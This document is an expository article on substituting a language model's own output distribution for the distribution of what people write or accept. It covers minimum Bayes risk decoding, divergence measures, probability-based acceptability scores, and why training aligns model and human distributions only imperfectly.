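# Using a Language Model's Own Distribution in Place of the Human Distribution of Acceptable Outputs

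## What is being substituted for what, and who relies on it?

A language model is a statistical model that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, usually given some input, such as a question or a sentence to translate. Its probabilities over all possible outputs for one input make up the *model distribution*. The people who build translation systems, summarisers and chatbots mostly care about what a person would write in reply to that input, or what a reader would accept. They cannot observe either for a new input without asking a few hundred people each time. The model's probabilities are already available, so many methods use those instead.

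The *human production distribution* is how often people in a stated population, such as professional translators, would write each output given the same input. The *acceptance rate* of an output is the share of readers in a stated population who would find it acceptable. Acceptance rates, unlike production frequencies, need not sum to one, because the same reader can accept "Hi", "Hello" and "Good morning".

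### How a model gives a probability to a text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given the input and the tokens so far, the network computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

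p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the output tokens, up to a special end token. Since each factor is at most one, even an ordinary text has a tiny probability. For example, ten tokens with probability 0.45 each have a joint probability of about 0.0003.

Training sets these numbers. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes training as maximum-likelihood estimation, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the text in a large corpus. A model with only this training is a *base model*. Developers then usually turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, a later round of training on instructions, human preferences or rewards. A base model estimates how often a passage turns up in text of the kind it trained on, so a high probability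 means, in Aboulalaâ's phrase, "typical, not correct".

*Decoding* is any procedure for producing a text from a model's distribution. The simplest is *ancestral sampling*, which draws the first token at random from the model's unaltered probabilities, then the second given the first, and so on. This produces each whole text with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. The drawback is that it sometimes draws from the long tail of unlikely tokens. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and every later token will be conditioned on it.

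Practitioners therefore tend to alter the probabilities before sampling a token. *Temperature* scaling raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Other procedures don't sample at random. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, and beam search keeps several partial texts at each step to search for the text with the highest overall probability.

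### Measuring a mismatch

Calling a model distribution "close" to a human one requires a measure of distance, and this field often uses two. Suppose 40% of people in an office open an email with "Hello" and 60% with "Hi", while a model gives "Hello" a probability of 90% and "Hi" 10%.

*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how badly one distribution predicts draws from another. For draws from P and predictions from Q, the definition is

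KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)].

With people as P and the model as Q, the divergence is 0.4 · log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75 in natural logarithms. With P and Q swapped, it is about 0.55. The two directions measure different things, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. Training a base model amounts to minimising the divergence with the corpus as P, which heavily penalises the model for giving almost no probability to something people do write.

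*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outputs. In the email case it is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and it is the same in either direction. If the model's probability for "Hi" dropped from 10% to 0.1%, the total variation distance would only rise to about 0.6, while the KL divergence of people from the model would rise from 0.75 to about 3.5. Once the model's probability for an output is small, reducing it further barely changes the total variation distance but can greatly increase this KL divergence.

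Total variation distance is also the most that the average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ between what people write and what the model writes.

### The substitution itself

Those two averages are the heart of the matter. A method calls for an average over outputs drawn from people, and it takes the average over outputs drawn from the model. The move is easiest to see in the literature on *minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding*, which chooses the candidate with the highest average utility against samples from the model. A *utility function* u(h, r) scores how well output h would serve if r were the right answer; in practice it is usually a similarity metric. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, set out the derivation for machine translation in three lines, which in slightly simplified notation run:

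1. Choose h to maximise Σ u(h, r) · P_human(r | x), summing over all possible references r.
2. Choose h to maximise Σ u(h, y) · P_model(y | x), summing over all possible outputs y.
3. Choose h to maximise the plain average of u(h, y) over a finite set of samples y from the model.

The first line states the goal. The second replaces the human distribution with the model distribution; the stated reason is that the human distribution is unknown. Going from the second line to the third introduces ordinary sampling error. A *pseudo-reference* is a model sample used in place of a human-written reference.

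In the email example, if the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, "Hi" scores 0.6 and "Hello" 0.4 when averaged over people, so "Hi" is the right choice. Averaged over the model's distribution, "Hello" scores 0.9 and "Hi" 0.1, so the substitution selects the wrong greeting. Drawing more samples from the model would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the choice.

The practice is older than neural language models. *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) defined the risk of a translation under "the true distribution" that describes translations of human quality, noted that nobody has access to it, and used statistical translation models in its place. *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Goel and colleagues, 2004) made the same concession about speech. The substitution has since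 become almost routine. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) and *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) both write the human distribution into the objective and replace it with a model's in the next equation.

Freitag and colleagues listed three pitfalls of the method, the first being that a large divergence between the model and human translators will affect the result. They concluded that their English–German systems avoided this problem, because candidates chosen with pseudo-references also scored higher against real human references. With one learned metric as the utility, the score on English-to-German news rose from 71.6 for beam search to 79.0. This is good evidence that the model's average could rank candidates usefully on this task. It is weaker evidence that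 the model's distribution matches the human one, since a distorted average can still rank the better candidate first.

Their paper also shows how large the gap can be. For a German sentence saying that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage", beam search produced the literal "with announcement", with a log-probability of −2.82. One human translator wrote "predictably", and the model gave that sentence −18.1. If these are natural logarithms, the model rated the clumsy translation about four million times as probable as the good one.

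Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, called the substitution the core assumption of MBR decoding and looked for a way to test it. If model samples approximate the human distribution, a human reference placed among them should not look anomalous. They scored how anomalous the references looked among samples from half a dozen sampling settings, in four translation directions, and compared these scores with the quality of the resulting translations. When the anomaly score used the 25 nearest samples, settings under which the references looked less anomalous gave better translations, with a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.94. The correlation fell below 0.4 when the score used all 100 samples, which Ohashi and colleagues attributed to outliers. The differences in quality were also small, under one point on the metric's hundred-point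 scale.

Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 beat ancestral sampling in all four translation directions, so the best stand-in for human translators was a truncated version of the model's distribution rather than the full distribution.

Ichihara and colleagues bound the utility, averaged over people, that a user loses by choosing with n model samples instead of with the human distribution. One part of the bound is sampling error, whose main term halves when n quadruples. The other part reflects the assumption that the model distribution matches the human one. It is twice the Wasserstein distance between them, roughly the least average change needed to turn one into the other, where changes count for more if they can alter the utility more. Taking more samples does not reduce this part. The proof needs a utility of a particular mathematical form, which several of the best translation metrics lack,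 and the bound can be very loose. For a utility between 0 and 1, twice the total variation distance can serve as the second part. In the email example that is 1, the largest possible loss, while the actual loss is 0.2.

Estimating the model's distribution more accurately from samples does not bring that distribution closer to the human one, though the two improvements are easy to confuse. Jinnai and colleagues replaced the observed frequencies of sampled texts with the model's own probabilities for them, rescaled. In their worked example with five samples, this cut the KL divergence from the model distribution from 0.81 to 0.69, and the method improved results on several tasks. But because the divergence is measured from the model's distribution, the reduction does not show that the estimate moved closer to the human distribution.

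The substitution is still used, including where the human output is a judgment rather than a text. *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (Lyu, Song and Qu, 2026) applies it to marking errors in translations. The paper defines the score of a set of marks as its expected utility under the distribution of human annotations, then approximates this score with 256 samples from an open-weight model. Models trained on the highest-scoring marks agreed better with human annotators on the location and severity of errors than models trained on human annotations did (0.933 against 0.915 on the paper's main measure). This result compares two kinds of training label and does not measure how closely the samples matched the spread of human opinion. The samples also did not come from the model's unaltered distribution, because the temperature was 2.0 and only the ten most likely tokens were eligible at each step.

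Lyu and colleagues also justify giving every sample equal weight by arguing that the model's probabilities are unreliable. But they kept duplicates, and as Freitag and colleagues point out, a text with a higher probability appears more often among independent samples. The sampler's probabilities therefore still affect how much total weight each text gets.

Some papers leave the human distribution out of the objective. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) defines the MBR choice by expected utility under the model distribution, so its equations contain no substitution. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, using a "target distribution" of which the model is a possibly imperfect version. Even when the equations contain no substitution, judging the chosen output by human references or ratings reintroduces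 it, and most of these methods are evaluated that way.

In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) treat the choice of distribution as an open design decision. One interpretation, which they attribute to earlier work, is that the model is a "weak proxy" for the human distribution and the true aim is to minimise error under the human distribution. They list the pooled outputs of several models, or one model's distribution after a correction for text length, as other reasonable choices. The usual single-model average therefore needs an argument, like any other choice.

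### Who relies on it

The same move occurs well outside MBR decoding, often with no equation to mark the spot. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods for generating text, start from a user who has some measure of "acceptability" for outputs. They rescale it into a target distribution and ask for a generator that comes close to it. Since we typically do not know how to measure acceptability, they go on, algorithms optimise a proxy, and for some of them the proxy is the model's own probability. Here the missing quantity is what people accept, whereas the MBR papers lack what people write. Five uses of the model distribution depend on one or the other:

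- Sampling: an application shows the user a random draw from the model, on the assumption that it will resemble something a person might have written.
- Search for the most probable output: beam search and its relatives treat high model probability as a sign of quality, although *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) cites earlier findings that it does not reliably track human preferences.
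- Consensus decoding: MBR and similar methods pick the output that agrees best with the model's other outputs, which stand in for a panel of human references.
- Majority voting: a system samples many solutions to a problem and returns the most frequent final answer, a procedure that *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) interprets, for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, as MBR decoding with exact match as the utility.
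- Limits on optimisation: developers who train a model towards a higher reward often penalise its KL divergence from an earlier version of itself, and one argument for such limits is that behaviour a base model would find ordinary is behaviour a person might plausibly have produced.

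## Is what people write the same as what people accept?

The human production distribution and the acceptance rate are easy to confuse because both give each text a number between 0 and 1. For a given input, such as a request the recipient has to turn down, let p(y) be the share of writers who would reply with exactly the text y, and a(y) the share of readers who would accept it. The values of p must add up to one across all texts, so if more writers use one wording, fewer use the others. Acceptance rates have no such limit, because the same reader can accept many wordings. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) notes that nobody has an explicit formula for p, so researchers can only study it through texts that people wrote.

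Suppose that 20% of people refuse the request with the same stock sentence, "Sorry, I can't help with that." Another 60% write a longer refusal, spread evenly over a thousand wordings, so each wording has a probability of 0.06%. The remaining 20% do something else. If readers would accept all 1,001 refusals equally, a(y) is the same for each, but p(y) is about 330 times as high for the stock sentence as for any longer one, only because there are so many ways to write a longer refusal. People write longer refusals three times as often as the stock one, yet a ranking by probability puts the stock one first. A model that matched people perfectly would produce the same ranking.

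### One answer, many wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied this effect in multiple-choice tests, where researchers often take the option with the highest model probability as the model's answer. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list. But the model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list, and "Puddle" can then have a higher probability than "Whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability.

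Even a trivial change of wording can greatly change how probable a string is. As a reason for a bar closing, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the first is about 55 times as probable. Holtzman and colleagues then measured how probable each reason made the statement that the bar had closed. Both reasons now scored about −12, because the same string was being scored in both cases and the two wordings no longer competed for probability.

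Most questions are hard to reverse like this, so they proposed dividing the probability of an answer given the question by its probability after a short generic prompt, such as the word "because". An answer then scores well if the question makes it much more likely than it otherwise would be. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. It also lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easier science test, where many right answers were stock phrases. Dividing by how common an answer is removes useful evidence when correct answers tend to be common.

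Splitting can't explain every wrong ranking. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, a 2023 follow-up, measures the competition by subtracting each option's own probability from the total probability of its synonyms, then adding up the differences. It also gives a simple test of whether competition is harmless. If a model gives one option 55%, another 20% and all unlisted strings together 25%, then adding all of that 25% to the second option would raise it only to 45%, still below the first. In open-ended writing there is no short list of options, and almost all the probability lies outside any two texts one might compare, so the test can rarely show that competition is harmless.

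### Written but rejected, accepted but unwritten

In the refusal example, people accept everything they write, and only the frequencies are misleading. But people also write things that readers reject, most clearly when they make common mistakes. *DaLA* (2025), a test of Danish, makes correct sentences unacceptable in 14 ways, which are based on errors common in written Danish. A base model trained on ordinary Danish text should therefore give such errors a fair amount of probability.

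A resumptive pronoun is an extra pronoun that fills a gap in a sentence, as in "She's the neighbour who I can never remember what her name is." Speakers regularly produce these pronouns but judge them highly unacceptable, according to *Shared syntax between comprehension and production* (Morgan, von der Malsburg and colleagues, 2020). *Resumptive pronouns form on-line dependencies with fillers in English* (Han, Block and colleagues, 2026) cites several corpus and production studies confirming that English speakers often use them in long or otherwise awkward sentences. One family of explanations attributes their use to processing pressures on the speaker. If that is right, how often people produce a structure partly reflects difficulties that a reader doesn't share.

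How people judge them is less settled. Ackerman, Frazier and Yoshida (2018), in *Resumptive Pronouns Can Ameliorate Illicit Island Extractions*, argue that the apparent split comes from a difference in method, since the pronoun's benefit appears only when participants can compare alternative sentences. On this account, a person might rate a sentence with the pronoun poorly on its own and still prefer it to the version without. So a(y) depends on the question readers are asked as well as on the text.

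What people accept also depends on how much they check. Many people will write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a reader who accepts this at first may reject it after looking it up. A belief this popular can also win a majority vote. A medical chatbot's answers need to be acceptable to people who have checked them, but most cheap ratings measure something closer to acceptance on first reading.

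Text can also be acceptable when people hardly ever write it. *Comparing linguistic judgments and corpus frequencies as windows on grammatical competence* (Kempen and Harbusch, 2008) compared ratings of German word orders with counts from several corpora. It found a "grammaticality–frequency gap": quite a few orders never occurred in the corpora, even though raters didn't judge them impossible. *The role of lexical frequency in the acceptability of syntactic variants* reports a similar result for Polish. Most Polish verbs that take an infinitive also allow a that-clause. The that-clause is rare, with fewer than 0.66 occurrences per million words in a corpus of 1.5 billion words, but its rarity didn't affect its acceptability.

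Frequency is still informative about acceptability. Flach (2020), in *Schemas and the frequency/acceptability mismatch*, agrees that raw corpus frequency predicts acceptability poorly, but attributes this to crude measures of frequency. Poliak, Chen and Gibson (2025), in *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures*, find that probability explains the ratings of questions such as "What did Mary whine that John bought?" The relation between frequency and acceptability seems to hold better within a narrow set of comparable sentences than across texts in general, and experiments with language models also suggest this.

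### Can a correction turn probability into acceptability?

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, first argue against the most obvious method, calling a sentence acceptable if its probability exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 0.01, at most 100 sentences can pass, because more than that would have a total probability above one. In general, a threshold of ε lets at most 1/ε sentences pass, but infinitely many sentences are acceptable, so no positive threshold works.

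Length and word choice cause most of the trouble. Joining two good sentences with "and" usually gives a good sentence with a far lower probability. "I saw a yak" is as acceptable as "I saw a cat", but "yak" is a much rarer word. Lau and colleagues therefore tested several corrections, including the *syntactic log-odds ratio* (SLOR):

SLOR(s) = [log p_model(s) − log p_words(s)] / length of s.

Here p_words(s) is the product of the overall frequencies of the words in the sentence. In a made-up example, the cat sentence has a model log-probability of −14 and a log p_words(s) of −22, while the yak sentence has −19 and −27. Each sentence has four words, so both score 2, and the penalty for "yak" disappears.

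The test sentences came from the British National Corpus. To vary their quality, Google Translate was used to put them into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. Online workers rated the naturalness of 2,500 originals and back-translations. For the best model, a small recurrent neural network, raw log-probability had a correlation of 0.32 with the average rating. SLOR, which corrects for sentence length and word frequency, raised this to 0.53, a substantial improvement given that the network had no training on judgments. A single person's ratings had a correlation of about 0.67 to 0.71 with the average of the others. However, on 133 sentences from a syntax textbook, the same correction lowered the network's correlation from 0.32 to 0.23. Those sentences were short and often had a single error in one place, which an average over the whole sentence can hide.

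The models in that study are long obsolete. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, repeated the exercise with two families of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, of up to 30 billion parameters. Their data were American speakers' ratings of 1,450 sentences from a linguistics journal. Instead of fixing the correction in advance, they fitted it to the ratings:

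score(s) = [log p_model(s) − β · log p_words(s) + γ] / length of s.

SLOR is the special case with β = 1 and γ = 0. For every model, the fitted β was below 1 and γ was above 0, so SLOR overcorrects for both word frequency and length. The new score's correlation with the ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's and up to 0.33 higher than raw log-probability's. For the models with the largest gain over SLOR, the new score closed 46% of the gap between SLOR and the agreement between two random halves of the raters (0.860). Larger models needed less correction for word frequency, which Tjuatja and colleagues attribute to those models' better prediction of rare words in context.

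This is encouraging for estimating acceptability from a model, but it weakens the case for using the model's distribution unchanged. The correction differs between models, and fitting it requires human acceptance ratings, which the substitution was supposed to make unnecessary. Scale also doesn't seem to have removed the problem of rare words. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tests the same grammatical contrasts with common and rare vocabulary, reports that models are robust in some respects and fragile in others.

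Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, offer an explanation of why probability works in some comparisons and fails in others. They treat a sentence as the result of two hidden variables: the message m that someone wants to convey, and whether that person conveys it grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s is then

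P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summing over messages and both values of g.

If errors are fairly rare, the probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly P(m), the probability of its message. The probability of an ungrammatical sentence is roughly that of the nearest sensible message, times a small penalty for the error. Comparing two sentences isolates the penalty only if they have the same message, because P(m) then cancels. For example, GPT-2 gave a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth usually talk about one moon.

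Hu and colleagues' tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese mostly fit this account. On standard pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the English sentences were pooled and the pairing ignored, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one no more than 75% of the time under any scoring formula, including SLOR, where chance is 50%. One of the two English models was Llama-3-70B, so small model size can't fully explain the weak separation.

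These experiments test a narrow kind of acceptability, mostly whether a sentence is well formed or natural. A reader of a summary or a medical answer also cares whether it is true, relevant and polite. Those qualities vary with the message, and differences in how probable the messages are make sentences hard to compare.

### What carries over to samples

Hu and colleagues found that the probabilities of good and bad sentences overlap heavily. They find this counterintuitive because language models almost always produce grammatical sentences when people sample from them in the usual ways. Part of the explanation is that how often sampling produces a bad sentence depends on the *total* probability of the bad sentences, which can be small even if many of them are individually more probable than many good ones. Lau and colleagues make the corresponding point about people, who mostly produce acceptable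 sentences.

A short derivation turns this into a guarantee. Let r(y) = 1 − a(y) be the share of readers who reject y, and let q(y) be the model's probability for it. Readers reject a share e = Σ p(y) · r(y) of what people write and a share Σ q(y) · r(y) of what the model produces under ancestral sampling. The difference between the two is

Σ [q(y) − p(y)] · r(y).

Texts that the model produces less often than people do can only lower this sum, so dropping them gives an upper limit. For the remaining texts, r(y) is at most 1, so the sum is at most the total amount by which q exceeds p, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The fraction of the model's samples that readers reject is therefore at most e plus this distance. If readers reject 3% of human replies and the distance is 0.10, they reject at most 13% of the model's replies.

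The figure would be 13% only if every reader rejected everything the model overproduces and accepted everything it underproduces. The actual figure may be much better. Suppose a model writes the stock refusal 80% of the time, never writes any of the longer ones, and otherwise matches people. The distance is 0.6, but readers reject no more than before, because the model has only replaced some acceptable refusals with another.

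*Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of such overproduction. Many models often name invented characters "Elara Voss", a name that didn't appear in public records or published text before 2023. Stories with this name add to the distance between model output and human writing, but someone who reads just one has little reason to object. An acceptance rate for single texts doesn't capture the objection a reader might well have after twenty.

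The guarantee supports sampling but not ranking texts by probability, because it puts little or no limit on how often readers reject most individual texts. If readers reject at most 13% of samples, then the rejection rate of a particular text y is at most 0.13/q(y), where q(y) is the model's probability of producing y. For a text with a probability of 20%, that limit is 65%. For one with a probability of 0.06%, the limit is far above 100%, so it rules nothing out, and nearly every text longer than a few words is even less probable. Suppose a model gives 10% to one garbled sentence and spreads the other 90% evenly over a thousand good replies, at 0.09% each. A random sample is garbled one time in ten, but choosing the most probable output gives the garbled sentence every time. How readers rate high-probability text in practice is a separate, empirical question.

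The derivation also assumes that the same readers judge human and model text by the same standard. If they mark a reply down because they know a machine wrote it, r(y) is no longer the same function on both sides and the bound fails. The derivation also requires q to be the distribution that the application samples from. Nucleus sampling or a lower temperature changes q and therefore the distance.

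### Whose acceptance?

Both p and a refer to a population, and the choice of population can matter as much as the choice of model. An acceptance rate of 50% might mean that every reader is lukewarm, or that half are happy and half are offended. Lau and colleagues studied a version of this problem by having workers rate sentences on a sliding scale. For comparison, the workers also rated how even or odd numbers were and how fat or thin people in pictures were. They rarely used the middle of the scale for numbers but often did for body weight, and the sentence ratings looked like the body-weight ratings. So at least some middling averages come from people who each find a sentence half acceptable. A yes-or-no question produced nearly the same averages as the sliding scale (a correlation of 0.93), which means the averages alone couldn't have distinguished lukewarm readers from divided ones.

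Experts disagree too. When five linguistically trained native speakers judged whether 219 textbook sentences were odd in meaning or use, their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dataset builders often remove such disagreement. *JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese test of acceptability, leaves out sentences whose acceptability is known to vary between speakers. Lau and colleagues excluded workers who didn't consistently rate the original English sentences highly, or who rated nearly everything highly, and only 43% of workers passed in the sliding-scale task. These are reasonable ways to get clean data, but the remaining readers are a selected group. Exposure to ungrammatical language can also affect a person's judgments, as *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022) notes, so a different group of readers could accept the same sentences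 at different rates.

Samples of what people write also depend on how they are collected. Holtzman and colleagues point out that language models only capture what people are likely to write "on websites that are easily crawled". When researchers collect replies specifically for a dataset, their instructions affect what people write. In one of the dialogue datasets that Giulianelli and colleagues use, annotators were told to avoid short generic replies such as "Sure" and to write at least eight to ten words. "Sure" would therefore be rare in that sample even if people often say it and readily accept it.

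An average rejection rate can also hide a mismatch that mainly affects one group of readers. Suppose 90% of readers reject 1% of human replies, and the other 10%, perhaps second-language readers, reject 21%. The overall rate is 3%, as in the example above, and with a distance of 0.10 the overall limit is still 13%. But the bound also applies to each group separately, and the limit for the smaller group is 31%. If everything the model overproduces is text that only this group finds unacceptable, the group's rejection rate might rise from 21% to 31% while the overall rate rises only from 3% to 4%.

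## Why should training make a model agree with people, and what does it leave wrong?

If a model's distribution is within a small total variation distance of the human one, readers will reject its samples only slightly more often than they reject human text. The main reason to expect a small distance is the way developers train a base model. The training loss for a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Let p be the distribution that produced the corpus and q the model distribution. Over enough text, the average loss approaches the *cross-entropy*:

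−Σ p(y) · log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The entropy H(p) measures how varied the human outputs are and does not depend on the model, so lowering the loss lowers the KL divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the human distribution. In the email example, where 60% of people write "Hi" and 40% write "Hello", a model that matches these frequencies has an average loss of 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The model that writes "Hello" 90% of the time has a loss of 1.42, and the difference of 0.75 is the KL divergence.

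The mathematics is sound, but it describes a model at the minimum of the loss. A real model matches the human distribution only with enough data, a network that can represent that distribution, and a corpus written by the people whose outputs matter.

### What the argument assumes

Corpora rarely contain more than one continuation of the same long passage. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) note in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that the training loss treats the token that actually came next as if it had a probability of one. On a single email, a model minimizes this loss by giving the observed greeting all the probability. It ends up near a 60/40 split between greetings only because the same parameters also have to predict thousands of similar emails.

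The logarithmic loss works with single observations because its average over many of them equals the full cross-entropy. Total variation distance doesn't have this property. The distance between the model's distribution and one observed greeting is one minus the model's probability for that greeting. A perfect model averages 0.48, while a model that always writes "Hi" averages 0.40 and so scores better.

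The data premise is hard to test on real text, because nobody knows the true probabilities. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by training a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treating its output as a language, in which they could compute the exact probability of every sequence. They then trained new networks on a million sequences from this language. After about five passes, a new network estimated the probabilities of its training sequences almost exactly, but it still underestimated those of unseen sequences. Training on 30 million fresh sequences reduced this error at first, but then the improvement stopped.

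One of the new networks had the same architecture as the network that generated the language, so it could in principle have matched the language perfectly, and lack of capacity can't explain its error. But the models were small, and 30 million sequences is a tiny corpus by current standards, so the plateau may not carry over to today's models.

Limited capacity could also keep a model from matching the distribution of human text. A network condenses the context into d numbers and multiplies them by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary, where v is usually much larger than d. As a result, a table of the model's log-probabilities, with a row for each token and a column for each context, has a rank (roughly, the number of independent patterns in it) of at most d + 1. If the same table for human writers has a higher rank, some error is unavoidable. Finlayson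 and colleagues illustrate this *softmax bottleneck* with a toy model that has d = 1 and three tokens, whose outputs all lie on a single curve in the triangle of possible distributions. Earlier researchers conjectured that the human table does have a higher rank, but nobody can construct that table to check.

A model that fit its training data perfectly would match the corpus, not necessarily the people whose judgments matter. Finlayson and colleagues say it isn't entirely clear what the "true" distribution of a natural language means, and they use the distribution behind internet text as a "useful surrogate". Suppose the population of interest is professional translators, who wrote 10% of the relevant text in the corpus. A perfect model reproduces the mixture, so its total variation distance from the translators is 90% of the distance between them and everyone else. A prompt that signals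 the right population can partly make up for an unrepresentative corpus. If the prompt's wording is 20 times as common in translators' text as in other people's, the translators' share of the mixture rises from 10% to 69%.

The loss alone doesn't show how far a model falls short, because H(p) is unknown. Researchers usually report the loss as *perplexity*, which *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) defines as the exponential of the cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to 2.30 nats per token. Of these, perhaps 2.20 come from the variety of human writing and 0.10 from the model's error, but other splits are possible. H(p) is the same for two models tested on the same text, so perplexity can show which has the smaller divergence from the corpus distribution, but not how small that divergence is.

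A low loss also gives a weak guarantee for long texts. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). To guarantee a distance of at most 0.10 this way, the KL divergence for the whole text must be no more than 0.02 nats. For a text of 200 tokens, that is 0.0001 nats per token, which would change a perplexity of 10 by only 0.001.

### What a low loss can hide

Suppose people write each of two continuations half the time and never write two others, so the human probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). One model spreads its probability too widely and another too narrowly:

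| Model probabilities | KL(human‖model) | KL(model‖human) | Samples nobody would write |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.105 | infinite | 10% |
| (0.99, 0.01, 0, 0) | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0% |

Training minimises the divergence in the second column, so it favours the first model by a wide margin, even though nobody would write one in ten of that model's samples. The reverse divergence favours the second model. In *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) describe this as a conflict between recall (covering everything people write) and precision (writing only good outputs). They argue that precision matters more to users, because one bad output can leave a lasting impression, while users may not notice that a particular good sentence never appears.

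If a model matches the human distribution except that it gives a share ε of its probability to text nobody writes, its KL divergence from the human distribution is −log(1 − ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. At 0.5% per token, the divergence is about 0.005 nats, which raises a perplexity of 10 to 10.05.

The same 0.5% matters far more in generated text. The chance that a 200-token text contains no bad tokens is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of such texts contain at least one. Even at 0.1% per token, the rate in an example from Meister and colleagues, about 18% of 200-token texts would contain a bad token. To keep 95% of them free of bad tokens, the combined probability of all bad tokens would have to stay below about 0.026% at each step.

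An odd word is a problem mainly because the model has to continue from it. Readers forgive plenty of odd words. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, show an extreme case with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in a corpus. Its samples were locally coherent until the researchers mixed in a little of the uniform distribution, which gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability. Once the sampler drew a word that the counts ruled out, the text collapsed into strings such as "exchanged Volvo compositionsbackground prostate", because the corpus had no examples of the new four-word history and the model could only draw from the uniform distribution. Neural networks generalise to new contexts much better than counts do, but after an odd word they too have to continue from text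 unlike their training data.

### The model as a blurred copy of human writing

Hewitt and colleagues propose that neural models behave somewhat like the smoothed 5-gram model. They write the next-token distribution as a mixture:

q = λ · p + (1 − λ) · u.

Here p is the true distribution, u is close to uniform, and λ is close to 1. The reasoning is that the loss becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that then occurs, so a model that can't identify exactly which words are impossible has to give every word a little probability. Many models are also trained on each text only once, so they are always predicting new text.

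If this account is right, a word that people never write in a given context can get a probability of at most about four in a million (0.2/50,000), assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 and λ of at least 0.8. Any word well above that must be one that people sometimes use there. Hewitt and colleagues call the mixture an idealised assumption, and in their experiments they searched cut-offs between 0.0001 and 0.001, far higher than four in a million. Either the surplus probability is less evenly spread than the account assumes, or removing many legitimate rare words does little harm.

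LeBrun and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their artificial language, models gave sequences too *little* probability, and the shortfall was largest for the rarest ones. Some shortfall was certain, because the model's log-probability minus the true one, averaged over sequences from the language, equals −KL(p‖q), which is negative for any imperfect model. Where the missing probability went is more informative. When the researchers damaged sequences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions, the model gave the heavily damaged ones too much probability, while the common sequences hadn't gained any.

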